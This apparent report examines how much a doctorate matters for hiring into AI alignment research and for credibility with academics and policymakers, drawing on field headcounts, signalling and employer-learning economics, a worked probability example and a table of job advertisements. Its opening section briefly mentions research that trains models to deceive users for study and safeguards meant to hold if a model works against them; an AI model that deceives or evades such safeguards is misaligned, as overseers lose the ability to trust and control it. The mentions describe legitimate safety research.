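# How much a PhD matters for alignment hiring and for credibility with academics and policymakers

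## Alignment research, its employers and the doctorate

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their designers and users intend. Alignment researchers work at AI companies, nonprofits, government institutes and universities. Some, but not all, have a doctorate (PhD), the highest university degree. The value of the degree in this field matters to anyone deciding whether to spend years earning one, whom to hire, or whose claims to trust. That value is hard to measure, mainly because people with doctorates also differ from people without them in other ways.

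### What alignment researchers do

Alignment researchers worry that an AI system may pursue something other than what people wanted from it. *AI safety technical research*, an 80,000 Hours career guide, parts of which describe the field as of 2023, calls such a system misaligned and attributes the worst risks from AI largely to misaligned systems that seek power. It treats deliberate misuse of AI as a separate danger. The term "AI safety" covers both, and most job titles and headcounts use it, so figures for alignment alone are scarce.

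Most alignment research consists of experiments on existing models. Interpretability researchers look inside a neural network for the computations that produce a given behaviour. Others train a model to have a known flaw, such as a tendency to deceive its users, to study it under controlled conditions. Some measure whether a model can do something dangerous, or design safeguards intended to hold even if the model works against them. This work involves a lot of programming, and a finished experiment usually produces code and numbers that another team can check.

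Theorists work mainly by argument and mathematics, often about systems that nobody has built yet. They typically start with a property that would make a system safer and state it precisely enough to prove things about it. Then they look for a training method that would produce the property, or a test that would reveal whether a system has it. A well-known example is the problem Christiano, Cotra and Xu called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a system to report what it knows when a false report might look just as good to the people grading it. Such work can be right and important without producing anything to run. A reader who cannot follow the mathematics may have little to judge the work by except who wrote it, which is one reason to consider theorists separately.

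The division is not sharp. 80,000 Hours describe a spectrum, and they suggest leading an experimental team as one route into theory.

### Who employs them, and how many there are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the best available headcount. It estimates that in September 2025 the field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 300 and 100. If technical work has kept growing at 21% a year, the rate that fitted the data up to 2025, the technical figure would now be about 730. In a labour market this small, a few dozen hiring managers can set hiring norms.

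Four kinds of employer matter for alignment hiring. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general models. By the 2025 estimate, Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Research nonprofits are mostly smaller. On the same count, METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, had 31 people, and Redwood Research, which works on containing models that may be unsafe, had ten. Government safety institutes test and study advanced AI. The largest is the UK AI Security Institute, with 50 technical staff and 25 in governance. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, appears only on the estimate's non-technical list, with ten people. University groups usually form around one professor, such as David Krueger's group, with 15 people, or David Bau's interpretability group, with 12.

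Of the 604 technical staff, about 90 work at frontier labs, 50 in government and 130 in university groups. The remaining 330 or so work at nonprofits, training programmes and small companies. Some of those programmes are fellowships, which are mentored research placements of a few months that employers often hire from.

These numbers are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated staff from their websites, which are a poor guide to how many employees of a large company work on safety. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, replied that the method counts people at organisations that brand themselves as AI safety, and so misses many academics who do the same work under another name. He thought his own group had about 18 technical staff, while the table lists ten. The most likely error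 that matters here is therefore an undercount of university staff. Doctorates are the norm in universities, so any estimate of how common the degree is in the field depends on how many academics are counted.

Only about a dozen of the 604 belong to organisations that the table lists under theoretical research or "agent foundations", the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. Four of those are at the Alignment Research Center, one of the few places that hire people purely to do theory. The true number of theorists is higher, because the table lists some at labs and universities under other headings. 80,000 Hours think that most junior posts in theory are in academia and give a PhD position as their example, so for some theorists the doctorate is itself the job.

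### Scientists and engineers

Employers commonly divide technical posts between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists mainly decide what to investigate, design the study and interpret the result. Engineers build and run the software for the study, which at a frontier lab can mean training large models across many machines. In experimental work, engineers are researchers too, because much of what a team learns comes from getting the experiment to run.

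Job titles are only a rough guide to authority. 80,000 Hours instead distinguishes research leads, who propose projects, manage people and set direction, from contributors, who carry out the research. Many contributors are engineers, but a scientist newly hired to work on someone else's project is also a contributor. 80,000 Hours adds that the line between lead and contributor is increasingly blurry at some large labs. A claim about whether "researchers" need a PhD may be true of people who run teams but false of those who write the code, and both may have "research" in their titles.

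### What a doctorate consists of

*Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, the yearly report on new doctorates by the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), defines a research doctorate as a degree that prepares students to make original intellectual contributions to a field, requires a dissertation or an equivalent project, and is not mainly a qualification to practise a profession. This excludes medical and law degrees such as the MD and the JD. Of the people who earned research doctorates in the United States in 2024, 98.5% earned a PhD, so the two terms are nearly interchangeable.

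British universities apply a similar standard. The 2014 national framework, reproduced in UKCGE's *About Postgraduate Research*, requires a doctoral candidate to have produced new knowledge that advances the subject, would pass peer review and deserves to be published. Examiners decide whether the candidate has done so. At the University of Leicester, for instance, the internal examiner reads the thesis and files an independent report before the oral examination. The internal examiner and an external examiner then conduct the examination and make a joint decision. They may ask for minor or major amendments to the thesis.

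Formally, a PhD certifies that its holder has at least once completed original research to a standard that specialists accepted. It certifies nothing about alignment unless the thesis was on that subject. A doctorate in particle physics and a doctorate on the inner workings of language models confer the same title. The title also does not show how much of the research direction came from the supervisor, or whether the holder can write software that a team could use.

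According to NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*, people who earned doctorates at US universities in 2024 had taken a median of 5.6 years from the start of the doctoral programme in computing and 5.3 in mathematics. Counted from the bachelor's degree, the medians were 8.2 and 7.0 years, because many people study or work in between. Consistent with this, 72% of the computing graduates in NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* had also earned a master's degree, and the median age at graduation was just under 31.

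European doctorates look shorter. The Salzburg Principles, which education ministers added to their common framework for European higher education in 2005, recommend that a doctorate normally take three to four years of full-time work. *Doctoral education in Europe today* (Marti and Peneoasu, 2025) surveyed 217 universities, of which 40% reported an average within that range, down from 51% in the 2017/2018 survey. Another 28% reported four and a half years, and 26% reported five or more. Comparing these figures with the American ones somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the European framework places the doctorate after separate bachelor's and master's degrees, while an American student may earn the master's during the doctorate and have those years counted. The American figures are also medians across individual graduates, whereas the European ones are averages that universities reported.

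A PhD takes years, but a student with a suitable supervisor can spend all of them on alignment. The Salzburg Principles treat doctoral candidates as early-stage researchers and professionals who contribute new knowledge.

### Three things that a doctorate might change

Suppose two people apply for the same research post with the same three papers, which they wrote together as joint first authors. One has a doctorate, and the other came to the project from a software job and doesn't. The employer interviews only the applicant with the doctorate.

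An employer may interview only one of two equally able and skilled applicants because only that one has a PhD. This is the credential effect, which is what the degree itself adds when ability, skill and published work are the same. The definition applies whatever the employer's reasons. A recruiter may have filtered out every application without "PhD" on it, or a manager may have guessed what people with doctorates are usually like.

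But candidates with the same papers may still differ in skill. The graduate may have written a better research proposal because she had spent five years learning to tell a promising question from a dead end. 80,000 Hours says the main benefit of a PhD is probably practice in setting and carrying out one's own research agenda. The training effect is any advantage that comes from skills gained during the doctorate.

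A third possibility is that she would have written the better proposal even without the doctorate. Doctoral programmes choose their students, and students choose whether to apply and whether to finish, so someone who was already unusually good at mathematics, or unusually stubborn, is more likely to earn the degree. The selection effect is the part of the difference that existed before the doctorate began.

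What an outsider can see is only the total:

observed difference = credential effect + training effect + selection effect

A doctorate may not add the same amount to every application, and might count for more on a thin one than on a strong one. If a hypothetical lab interviewed 40 of every 100 applicants with doctorates and 15 of every 100 without, the gap would be 25 points. That gap could arise whether the lab rejected some applicants without doctorates unread or hid every applicant's education and picked the best work samples.

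Whether the credential, the training or selection matters depends on who is asking. A student deciding whether to start a PhD should consider the credential and the training but not selection, because she has the same existing talent whether or not she enrolls. An employer deciding whether to look mainly at applicants with doctorates should consider training and selection, because both bear on how well a person will do the work. For an experienced researcher who already has the skills but no PhD, the credential effect is almost all that matters.

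Most of the available evidence is not enough to separate the three effects. If a lab's senior researchers mostly have PhDs, any of the effects, or any mixture of them, would produce that pattern. Asking people does not necessarily help, because those who give hiring advice often combine the effects, reasonably for their purposes. 80,000 Hours write that "having a PhD (or being the sort of person that could get one)" would help to show fitness for the work. This covers both the qualification and the kind of person who could earn it. Job advertisements that accept a "PhD or equivalent experience" are similarly ambiguous about what the employer wants.

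Comparing people with equal publication records is better than comparing everyone, but it can still mislead. Doctoral students write papers with years of paid time and a supervisor's help, so a person who matched their record in the evenings, without either, may well be more able. If so, the comparison would understate the value of the credential. It also excludes part of the effect of doctoral training, because much of that training is learning to write good papers.

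Another difficulty with training is that people who skip the PhD also learn during those years. They may spend the same five years as engineers on a research team and learn a great deal. The training effect is the difference between the two educations, and it could be negative for someone whose alternative was very good.

Researchers can isolate the credential effect experimentally by sending out applications or papers that are identical except for the line that mentions the degree, and comparing the responses. Separating the effect of training from that of selection is harder because no one can assign people to doctorates at random. Researchers usually follow the same people over time instead, or compare students who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. In a field of about 600 people, both methods quickly run short of cases to study.

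### Being hired and being believed

A PhD could matter both for getting hired and for being believed, which here means having one's work read, published, cited or acted on by people other than one's employer. It may matter more for one than the other.

Before hiring someone, an employer can set a test, run several interviews, call a former supervisor or offer a short trial. Afterwards it sees the person's work every day, so it has some chance of noticing if it gave a degree too much or too little weight. Audiences outside the organisation usually have less time and information, though how much less varies. Academics decide whose work to cite, whom to invite and whom to work with, and they can judge an argument for themselves when the subject is close to their own. Peer reviewers are academics with a narrower task, recommending whether a journal or conference should accept a paper. An author's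 degree cannot directly influence them in double-blind review, where they do not know who wrote the paper, but it could in single-blind review, where they do.

Regulators choose experts to employ, appoint or consult, and they may have technical staff who can check a claim. Legislators choose witnesses and decide how much weight to give their testimony, often on a subject that is new to them. A theorist who testifies cannot expect anyone in the room to go through the proof.

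## What a degree tells an employer who has other evidence: the theory

Economists disagree about whether people with more education earn more mainly because education trains them or because it selects people who were already more capable. An employer needs to know how much the degree still tells it about an applicant once it has read her papers or watched her work for a month. Most of the theory and nearly all of the data concern school and college, so applying them to doctorates takes some care.

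### Signalling

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, begins with an employer who cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be, and who may need a long time afterwards to find out. The employer does see some facts the applicant cannot change, such as age, and others the applicant can change, such as education. Spence calls the ones the applicant can change signals.

His example has two kinds of worker, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Studying teaches neither of them anything useful, but an amount of education *y* costs the weaker worker *y* and the better one only *y*/2, counting time and misery as well as money. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least *y*\* of education is worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and pays them accordingly. Nobody gains by studying beyond *y*\* or by stopping partway, so each worker chooses between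 *y*\* and no education.

- The weaker worker gets 1 without studying and 2 − *y*\* with it. She stays out if *y*\* is more than 1.
- The better worker gets 1 without studying and 2 − *y*\*/2 with it. She studies if *y*\* is less than 2.

If *y*\* lies between 1 and 2, only the better workers study. Their later performance confirms the employer's belief, even though nobody learned anything by studying. A threshold of 1.9 sorts people no better than one of 1.1 and costs the students more. If half the workers are of each kind, even the better ones would prefer to have no signal, because everyone would then earn 1.5.

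The result depends on study being easier for more able people. If it were equally hard for everyone, either everyone would study or nobody would, and the degree would carry no information. Doctorates plausibly meet this condition for research posts, since someone with a talent for research probably finishes sooner and suffers less. But Spence points out that how hard a signal is to acquire may depend on one kind of ability and not another. A PhD could therefore be good evidence about a future research scientist but poor evidence about an engineer.

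The cost of a doctorate includes the salary that the student gives up. In Spence's example both workers give up the same wage, because employers can't tell which one is better without the degree. In alignment, a programmer whom a frontier lab would hire today gives up far more than one it would reject. If enough of the ablest people take such offers instead of doing a doctorate, the degree becomes a weaker sign of ability, or even a sign of lower ability.

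A doctorate is also a single large unit of education. Spence shows that signalling can fail for this reason alone. If people in his example could get only one unit of education or three, three would not be worth it even for the better workers, and one would not deter the weaker ones.

A requirement can also persist when it gives employers no information. Suppose employers assume the worst of anyone who lacks some qualification, and the qualification costs the weaker worker 0.4 and the better one 0.2. With equal numbers of each, everyone gets it, because they earn 1.5 with it and would earn only 1 without it. Spence notes that if such beliefs drive some people out of a market altogether, employers never gain the experience that might change their minds. For example, a lab that interviewed only people with PhDs could keep believing, wrongly, that nobody else was any good.

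### Human capital and filters

According to human capital theory, people with more schooling earn more because of what they learned. Becker (1994), in *Human Capital Revisited*, argues that schooling raises earnings mainly by giving people knowledge, skills and a way of analysing problems. He grants that "credentialism obviously exists" but denies that it explains most of the link between schooling and pay. He argues that companies want to know how people perform at work and can learn little about that from their success at university. They would learn more from someone's six years in a job than from six more years of school, so if schooling only gave employers information, teenagers would go straight to work.

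This argument is good for degrees in general but weaker for doctorates when the job is a research post, because a doctoral student spends years doing something close to that job. It still applies when a doctorate is compared with a job on a research team, because the engineer who spent five years on the team has also produced evidence about her research, possibly better evidence than a thesis.

In Spence's example, the whole difference between the two groups is a selection effect, though he says signalling can also work when education is useful. For Becker, most of the difference is a training effect. Either way, there can be a credential effect, because an employer who cannot see skill directly will prefer the graduate to an equally skilled person who is self-taught.

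Kenneth Arrow proposed a third account in "Higher Education as a Filter" (1973). In his model, college adds nothing to anyone's productivity and only sorts people by ability. The college does this sorting when it admits students and again when it passes or fails them, whereas Spence's students sort themselves by deciding whether the degree is worth what it takes to earn. In passages that Econlib's *What Arrow Said* (2012) reproduces, Arrow says that he made the model one-sided on purpose, and that professional schools and undergraduate science courses clearly teach real skills.

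Burdett (1976), in *The Testing and Sorting Functions of Higher Education*, found a weakness in this model that matters to employers with other evidence. Arrow assumed that a student's school record equals her chance of graduating. Suppose a college admits equal numbers of students with records of 0.5 and 0.6. Slightly more of the second group graduate, so the average graduate is slightly better than the average entrant. But a graduate with a record of 0.6 is no better than anyone else with a record of 0.6, so an employer who had seen the records would learn nothing from the degree.

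Burdett calls this sorting because the college only rearranges information that already existed. He calls it testing only if the college produces new information about somebody. In his example, students have a record of 0.5, but half have a productivity of 0.6 and half 0.4. If the final examination fails all of the weaker half, an employer who already knew a graduate's record raises their estimate of the graduate's productivity from 0.5 to 0.6.

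Doctoral programmes both sort applicants and test them. Admissions committees typically read grades, recommendation letters and any early papers, so a lab that reads the same documents learns little more from knowing that a candidate was admitted. The years of research that follow test the student and produce new evidence. Sorting can still be useful to a lab that lacks the time to read everything, and Burdett notes that buying the result may be cheaper than collecting the records oneself.

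Thompson and Thompson (1975), in *On the Efficiency of a Competitive Equilibrium*, argue, against both Arrow and Spence, that further education may lower an employer's opinion of someone who does disappointing work there. An applicant with one weak paper after seven years of doctoral study might look worse than if they had never started.

### What employers learn after hiring

If employers use education to guess at ability, they should rely on it less as they see people work. Farber and Gibbons (1996), in *Learning and Wage Dynamics*, showed that the average pay gap between people with more and less schooling should stay the same even as this happens. Employers overestimate some graduates and underestimate others, and their later corrections cancel out. A steady pay gap is therefore no evidence that employers still care about the degree.

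Researchers sometimes have a measure of abilities that employers could not see at first, such as a test score that never appeared on a job application. Farber and Gibbons predicted that pay would become more closely related to such scores as workers gained experience. They found this in an American survey that followed young people from 1979, and the effect of schooling stayed roughly constant.

Altonji and Pierret (2001), in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, used the idea to test whether employers treat schooling as a stand-in for ability. They studied 2,976 men from the same survey, using scores from an aptitude test that the US armed forces developed. If employers do use schooling this way, they should at first pay men with more schooling partly for the ability that tends to go with it. Once employers can see ability directly, pay should depend more on ability, and schooling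 should have less effect on pay among men with the same score.

That is roughly what they found. Among men with the same test score, an extra year of education went with about 8.6% higher pay at the start of a career and 6.1% after ten years. A test score one standard deviation higher went with about the same pay at the start and 7.2% higher pay after ten years. The rise in the test score's effect is statistically significant, but the fall in the effect of schooling narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. A brother's or sister's wage, another clue to ability that employers would not normally have, also predicted pay better as the men gained experience. On-the-job training might explain why the test score came to matter more, but it would be odd for training to make schooling matter less. They accept that their data cannot fully separate the effects of training from those of employers learning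 about workers' ability.

The men averaged 12.7 years of education, so the sample can show very little about doctorates, and the outcome was pay, not hiring. Applying the result to a lab's recruitment is therefore an extrapolation, though a natural one. If a degree stands in for what an employer cannot yet see, it should count most at the first screen, when the employer has only an application, and less after each interview, trial and month of work.

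In an earlier paper on the same data, *Employer Learning and the Signaling Value of Education*, Altonji and Pierret (1996) concluded that signalling could account for only a limited part of the return to education, even if employers learn fairly slowly. That conclusion depends on strong assumptions. It would also be little reassurance to an applicant rejected at a lab's first screen, because the lab never sees her work.

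There are two reasons to expect employer learning to be slower in research. First, in the passages from Econlib, Arrow doubts that an employer can ever isolate one person's contribution to a complex production process, and a paper with fifteen authors presents the same problem. Second, a new employer may not know what the old one learned. Kim and Usui found in *Employer Learning, Job Changes, and Wage Dynamics* that what employers learn about high school graduates becomes known to the rest of the market, while what they learn about college graduates stays private. A researcher can show a new employer her published work, but if she spent four years on confidential work at a frontier lab, her degree, or the lack of one, may matter again when she moves.

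### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people apply for research posts at a lab, and 200 of them would be strong researchers. Of those 200, 60% (120 people) have a PhD, compared with 30% (240 people) of the other 800. An applicant with a PhD then has a 33% chance of being strong (120 out of 360), and one without has a 12.5% chance (80 out of 640).

If the lab can run only 360 work trials and knows nothing else about the applicants, it does best to give them all to the people with PhDs. One trial in three will then go to a strong applicant, rather than one in eight. But the lab will miss 80 of the 200 strong applicants because they don't have PhDs.

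Now suppose the lab can give every applicant a trial. Strong applicants pass 80% of the time and others 5% of the time, so strong applicants are 16 times as likely as others to pass. Among applicants with PhDs, 96 strong applicants and 12 others pass. Among those without, 64 strong applicants and 28 others pass. The table also includes a trial that strong applicants are 100 times as likely as others to pass.

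| What the lab knows | Chance of being strong, with a PhD | Chance of being strong, without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the applicant has a PhD | 33% | 12.5% | 21 points |
| Also passed a trial (16 times as likely) | 89% | 70% | 19 points |
| Also passed a trial (100 times as likely) | 98% | 93% | 5 points |

The first trial is a good one, but it barely narrows the gap. Before the trial, the odds that an applicant is strong are 1 to 2 with a PhD and 1 to 7 without. Passing multiplies both by 16, so the odds with a PhD are still three and a half times as high. The gap in percentage points closes only when both applicants are nearly certain to be strong. Passing a weak trial, which strong applicants were only four times as likely as others to pass, would widen the gap, to 67% against 36%.

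The trial still matters more than the degree. An applicant without a PhD who passes the first trial has a 70% chance of being strong, about twice that of an untested applicant with a PhD. Among applicants who pass, those with a PhD are still 19 percentage points more likely to be strong. This gap doesn't matter to a lab that hires anyone who is more likely than not to be strong, but a lab that wants to be 80% sure, or has only one place, would hire the applicant with the PhD.

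A trial of the second kind is hard to build because weaker applicants would have to pass it less than 1% of the time. A lab is more likely to get evidence that strong by combining sources. If strong applicants are ten times as likely as weaker ones to pass each of two independent tests, they are 100 times as likely to pass both. Months of direct collaboration, which hiring managers in the field tend to prefer to other evidence, might also provide evidence that strong.

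All these figures assume that the trial and the degree are separate evidence, meaning that among equally strong applicants, those with PhDs pass no more often than those without. The two will often overlap. Suppose PhD holders are more likely to be strong only because they are better at designing experiments, and the trial measures exactly that skill. Then the degree adds nothing once the lab has the trial result. With the first trial, 160 strong applicants and 40 others pass, and everyone who passes has an 80% chance of being strong, with or without a PhD.

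Other evidence can make a degree redundant if it is strong enough to nearly settle the matter, or if it measures the same thing as the degree, in which case it need not be especially strong. Burdett's employer, who has already seen the school records, has evidence of the second kind. Altonji and Pierret mention an older test of the same idea by Albrecht, who reasoned that education should matter less for applicants whom a current worker has recommended, because the employer has already learned from the recommendation part of what the education would have shown.

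In alignment hiring, a doctorate probably tells an employer less if they have already seen the candidate's published research than if they have seen only a short trial. A theorist's papers show much the same thing as her thesis would, so an employer who can follow them has little reason to ask whether she has a doctorate. A doctorate would add more to a two-week coding exercise, which shows nothing about whether someone can keep working on an unsolved problem for three years.

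### Outsiders who never see the performance

In these models, somebody eventually finds out how good the worker is. Spence's employer corrects its mistakes by continuing to hire people and seeing how well they work. Many of the people who judge alignment research get no such feedback. A regulator who takes advice about a kind of AI system that nobody has built may wait ten years to learn whether the advice was sound, or may never learn. That regulator could give doctorates too much or too little weight and never discover the error. Peer reviewers are better placed because the paper is itself a sample of the work, though a reviewer who cannot check the proof is closer to the top row of the table.

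The models also assume that only the employer's own opinion of the researcher matters. A nonprofit that writes reports for a ministry may be sure that its best researcher is excellent and still want a PhD on the cover because officials will look for one. Spence allows for this in a footnote, saying that education may signal things other than work potential, such as status, and that the returns from these signals should be added to the wage. This part of the degree's value remains even when the employer has nothing left to learn about the researcher. If this motive is common, we should expect employers to ask for doctorates more often when the job involves persuading officials or academics than when nobody outside the organisation will see the work.

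## What job advertisements ask for

None of fourteen recent advertisements for alignment and other AI safety research strictly requires a PhD, even though a degree should count most at this stage of hiring. Two ask for a PhD or an equivalent, four ask for a bachelor's degree or, in most cases, an equivalent, and eight require no degree.

### Fifteen advertisements

Five of the fourteen posts are at frontier labs. OpenAI's is *Researcher, Alignment*. Google DeepMind's two are *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) and *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026). Anthropic's two, both in alignment, are *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) in San Francisco and *Research Engineer / Scientist* in London. For comparison, the table also includes Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training*. Pre-training is the first stage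 of building a language model and is not mainly safety work.

Six posts are at government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) advertised three: *Misuse Red Team*, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* for its Model Transparency team, and *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* for a team that looks for misaligned behaviour in new models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advertised the other three: a research scientist to study AI systems in everyday use, engineers and scientists for its Agent Security team, and a computer scientist on its Partnerships team to develop technical guidelines.

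The remaining three are at nonprofits. Two are METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* and *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, and the third is a researcher post that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) advertised in 2025. The table doesn't include other nonprofits, such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and MIRI, which may ask for something different.

An equivalence clause lists a PhD but allows a substitute, as in "PhD or equivalent experience". A repost is a copy of a job advertisement on another site.

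| Employer and post | Date and source of text | Degree wording | Class | Other evidence wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, alignment researcher | Undated, own page | PhD or equivalent experience in research | Equivalence clause | Strong engineering, knowledge of alignment techniques |
| Google DeepMind, senior staff scientist, Gemini safety | June 2026, repost | PhD or equivalent practical experience | Equivalence clause | Six years in the field, one publication |
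| Google DeepMind, engineer, AGI safety | July 2026, repost | Bachelor's or equivalent practical experience | Lower degree named | Three years in software or machine learning |
| Anthropic, alignment, San Francisco | June 2026, repost | Bachelor's or equivalent combination | Lower degree named | Significant engineering, some AI research |
| Anthropic, alignment, London | Undated, repost | Bachelor's or equivalent combination | Lower degree named | Significant engineering, some AI research |
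| Anthropic, pre-training (comparison) | January 2026, own page | Master's or PhD | Lower degree named | Record of building complex systems |
| CAISI, computer scientist, Partnerships | Undated, repost | Bachelor's | Lower degree named | Ability to work with standards bodies |
| UK AISI, Misuse Red Team | Deadline September 2026, own page | None | No degree named | Peer-reviewed publications |
| UK AISI, Model Transparency | Deadline June 2026, own page | None | No degree named | Papers, blog posts or other public work |
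| UK AISI, Alignment Red Team | Deadline March 2026, repost | None | No degree named | One completed safety project, one year of professional programming |
| CAISI, research scientist | Early 2026, official notice | Education cannot qualify an applicant | No degree named | Peer-reviewed authorship, one year of specialised experience |
| CAISI, Agent Security | Undated, official notice | Education cannot qualify an applicant | No degree named | Expertise in AI software, machine learning research or cybersecurity |
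| METR, research | March 2026, repost | None | No degree named | Work tests, usually a trial |
| METR, evaluation execution | 2026, repost | None | No degree named | Strong software engineering |
| ARC, researcher | 2025, own page | None | No degree named | Theoretical background, puzzle test |

### Scientists and engineers

Google has the widest gap between its requirements for scientists and engineers. Applicants for a scientist role on the safety of its Gemini models need a PhD or equivalent practical experience, six years of work on machine learning and language models, and at least one paper in a machine learning conference or journal. Applicants for an engineer role on the AGI Safety and Alignment team need a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, three years in software or machine learning, and some experience working with research teams.

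Much of this gap may come from seniority. The scientist's post is at "senior staff" level, and whoever gets it will help set the direction of safety training and build a team to do it. The engineer's post has no such rank, but it also involves research into new alignment methods. Google DeepMind tells applicants for it that there are openings for both scientists and engineers, depending on their background, so someone with only a bachelor's degree could apparently apply and end up with a scientist's title. A fair comparison would need a scientist and an engineer of the same rank on the same team.

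Most of the other employers advertise engineer and scientist jobs together. OpenAI asks applicants for both to have a PhD or equivalent research experience, while Anthropic asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent. METR (2026) has merged applications for its engineer, scientist and research-lead jobs into a single posting.

UK AISI does not specify a degree for either job. The Misuse Red Team expects scientists to show that they can lead research, typically with a strong publication record. The Model Transparency team requires scientists to write good research proposals, choose productive research directions and find flaws in other people's arguments. Engineers must write production-quality code and understand what scientists need.

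A doctorate gives practice in nearly everything on the scientists' list, but in rather less of what is on the engineers' list. People with PhDs may therefore do better in applications for scientist posts even if nobody at UK AISI looks at the degree. That advantage would come from training or selection, and removing the PhD from an advertisement would not reduce either effect.

### Anthropic's alignment and pre-training posts

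In January 2026, Anthropic's advertisement for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* listed "Formal certifications or education credentials" among the things candidates did not need. On the same page, Anthropic required at least a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience, which is consistent with the list if experience alone is enough. By June, Anthropic had clarified the requirement slightly by accepting any equivalent combination of education, training and experience, and had kept the line about credentials.

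Anthropic's pre-training post from January 2026 was stricter, listing a master's degree or PhD in computer science, machine learning or a related field as the first qualification. But its logistics section had the same sentence as the alignment post, requiring only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. Most likely, the pre-training team wrote the list of qualifications and the logistics section came from a company template.

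Both posts were for research engineers at the same company, so neither the employer nor the job title explains the contrast. Pre-training involves designing model architectures and training algorithms, so it may depend more on what people learn in graduate school, or the two managers may have had different habits. The alignment side of the contrast still held in June 2026, but Anthropic may have changed the pre-training wording since January. Even in January, a master's degree was enough for the pre-training job, so that post was never evidence that Anthropic required a PhD.

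### What stands in for a doctorate

Publications are a common substitute for a PhD. Google asks applicants for its senior scientist role for at least one, with or without a PhD. CAISI asks its research scientist applicants for a record of authorship on peer-reviewed research. UK AISI asks applicants to its Misuse Red Team for peer-reviewed papers at leading machine learning venues, though it adds that its list gives examples of expertise and that nobody needs to meet every item.

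Asking for publications still favours people with doctorates. A programmer could meet Google's requirement of a single paper by spending a few months in a fellowship or helping with the experiments on someone else's project. Several papers at leading conferences are much harder to produce alongside another job, so an employer that requires them may get nearly the same applicants as one that requires a PhD.

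A requirement for a completed project is easier to meet without a doctorate. UK AISI requires applicants to its Alignment Red Team to have done at least one substantial project in AI safety, security or alignment that involved engineering, experiment design and analysis on frontier language models. It also asks for at least a year of professional Python programming. First-author papers at top conferences are desirable but not essential. A software engineer who had finished one good safety project could meet these requirements, and a PhD with ten papers on computer vision would not substitute for that project.

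For the Model Transparency post, UK AISI accepts an even broader range of evidence of good work, including technical publications, blog posts and other public contributions. It mentions AI safety training, such as the MATS fellowship programme, as a useful but optional signal for scientists. It does not list a doctorate among the useful signals.

Engineering experience matters in most of the advertisements, but employers measure it differently. Google specifies a number of years, while Anthropic asks for "significant" experience without defining it. METR generally gives no number for research posts, but it wants the engineer who runs its cloud services to have at least eight years of professional experience, which is longer than most people take to complete a doctorate. It does not require a degree for that post.

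METR says it judges applicants for research posts mainly by work tests, usually followed by an in-person trial. According to METR's *Careers*, the process may include a code screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and a trial of about two days, and METR generally pays applicants for the tests and the trial. An older general-interest form in METR's listings describes trials of one to four weeks. If METR has shortened its trials, an applicant's past work probably matters more in the final decision than it used to.

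Employers can see evidence of an applicant's work before the first interview. According to a copy of the application form for its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* role, Anthropic asks applicants for a link to their most relevant piece of work and for three projects they would be excited to do there. The answers give a reviewer some evidence of every applicant's research judgement, with or without a PhD, but only if the reviewer has time to read more than the CV.

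### What counts as equivalent

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both accept equivalent experience in place of a PhD, but OpenAI asks for experience "in research" and Google DeepMind asks for "practical" experience. On a plain reading, ten years of writing machine learning software for products might satisfy Google DeepMind but would not satisfy OpenAI. Neither company says how many years it requires, or whether a fellowship, a few papers or a spell as a research engineer would be enough.

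OpenAI puts its clause under a heading about who might thrive in the role, while Google lists its clause under minimum qualifications. A recruiter at Google may therefore have to reject anyone who fails the clause, whereas OpenAI has left itself room to ignore it. Google's clause sounds more demanding as a result, but Google also adds "equivalent practical experience" to the bachelor's degree in its engineer post. The phrase looks like standard company wording and may not reflect much of what Google's alignment researchers think a doctorate is worth.

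When a job advertisement asks for a PhD or equivalent experience, an applicant could take "equivalent" to mean either several years of original research, roughly what a doctoral student does, or being as useful to the team as a typical applicant with a PhD. A strong engineer with two years on a research team doesn't meet the first standard but may well meet the second.

Even if an employer intends to treat a PhD and equivalent experience equally, applicants without a PhD are at a disadvantage in the first screen. A recruiter can confirm a PhD in a few seconds but has to read and judge a work history to decide whether it is equivalent. A recruiter who is short of time or not technical will reject some applicants whose experience is equivalent. The size of this credential effect depends on who does the first screen, which the advertisements do not mention.

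### Government posts

CAISI states in its notices for the research scientist post and the Agent Security team that applicants cannot use education to qualify. The lower grade of the research scientist post requires a year of specialised experience, including a record of writing peer-reviewed publications and carrying out research from start to finish. For the higher grade, applicants must also have designed and led such research. The Agent Security team accepts expertise in building AI software, machine learning research, or cybersecurity.

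Doctoral research probably still counts under the rule, even though the degree itself does not. CAISI accepts unpaid as well as paid experience, and research done for a PhD is an obvious way to show authorship and a project carried out from start to finish. Applicants may also list the degree on their two-page résumé. CAISI sends everyone who meets the minimum, unranked, to the official who makes the choice, so that official will probably see who has a PhD.

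The computer scientist in the Partnerships team, by contrast, needs a bachelor's degree. The difference seems to come more from federal job categories than from the work. NIST, which houses CAISI, describes the AI research scientist as an "IT Specialist" in *Apply on USAJobs*, and federal standards set different education requirements for that category and for computer scientists.

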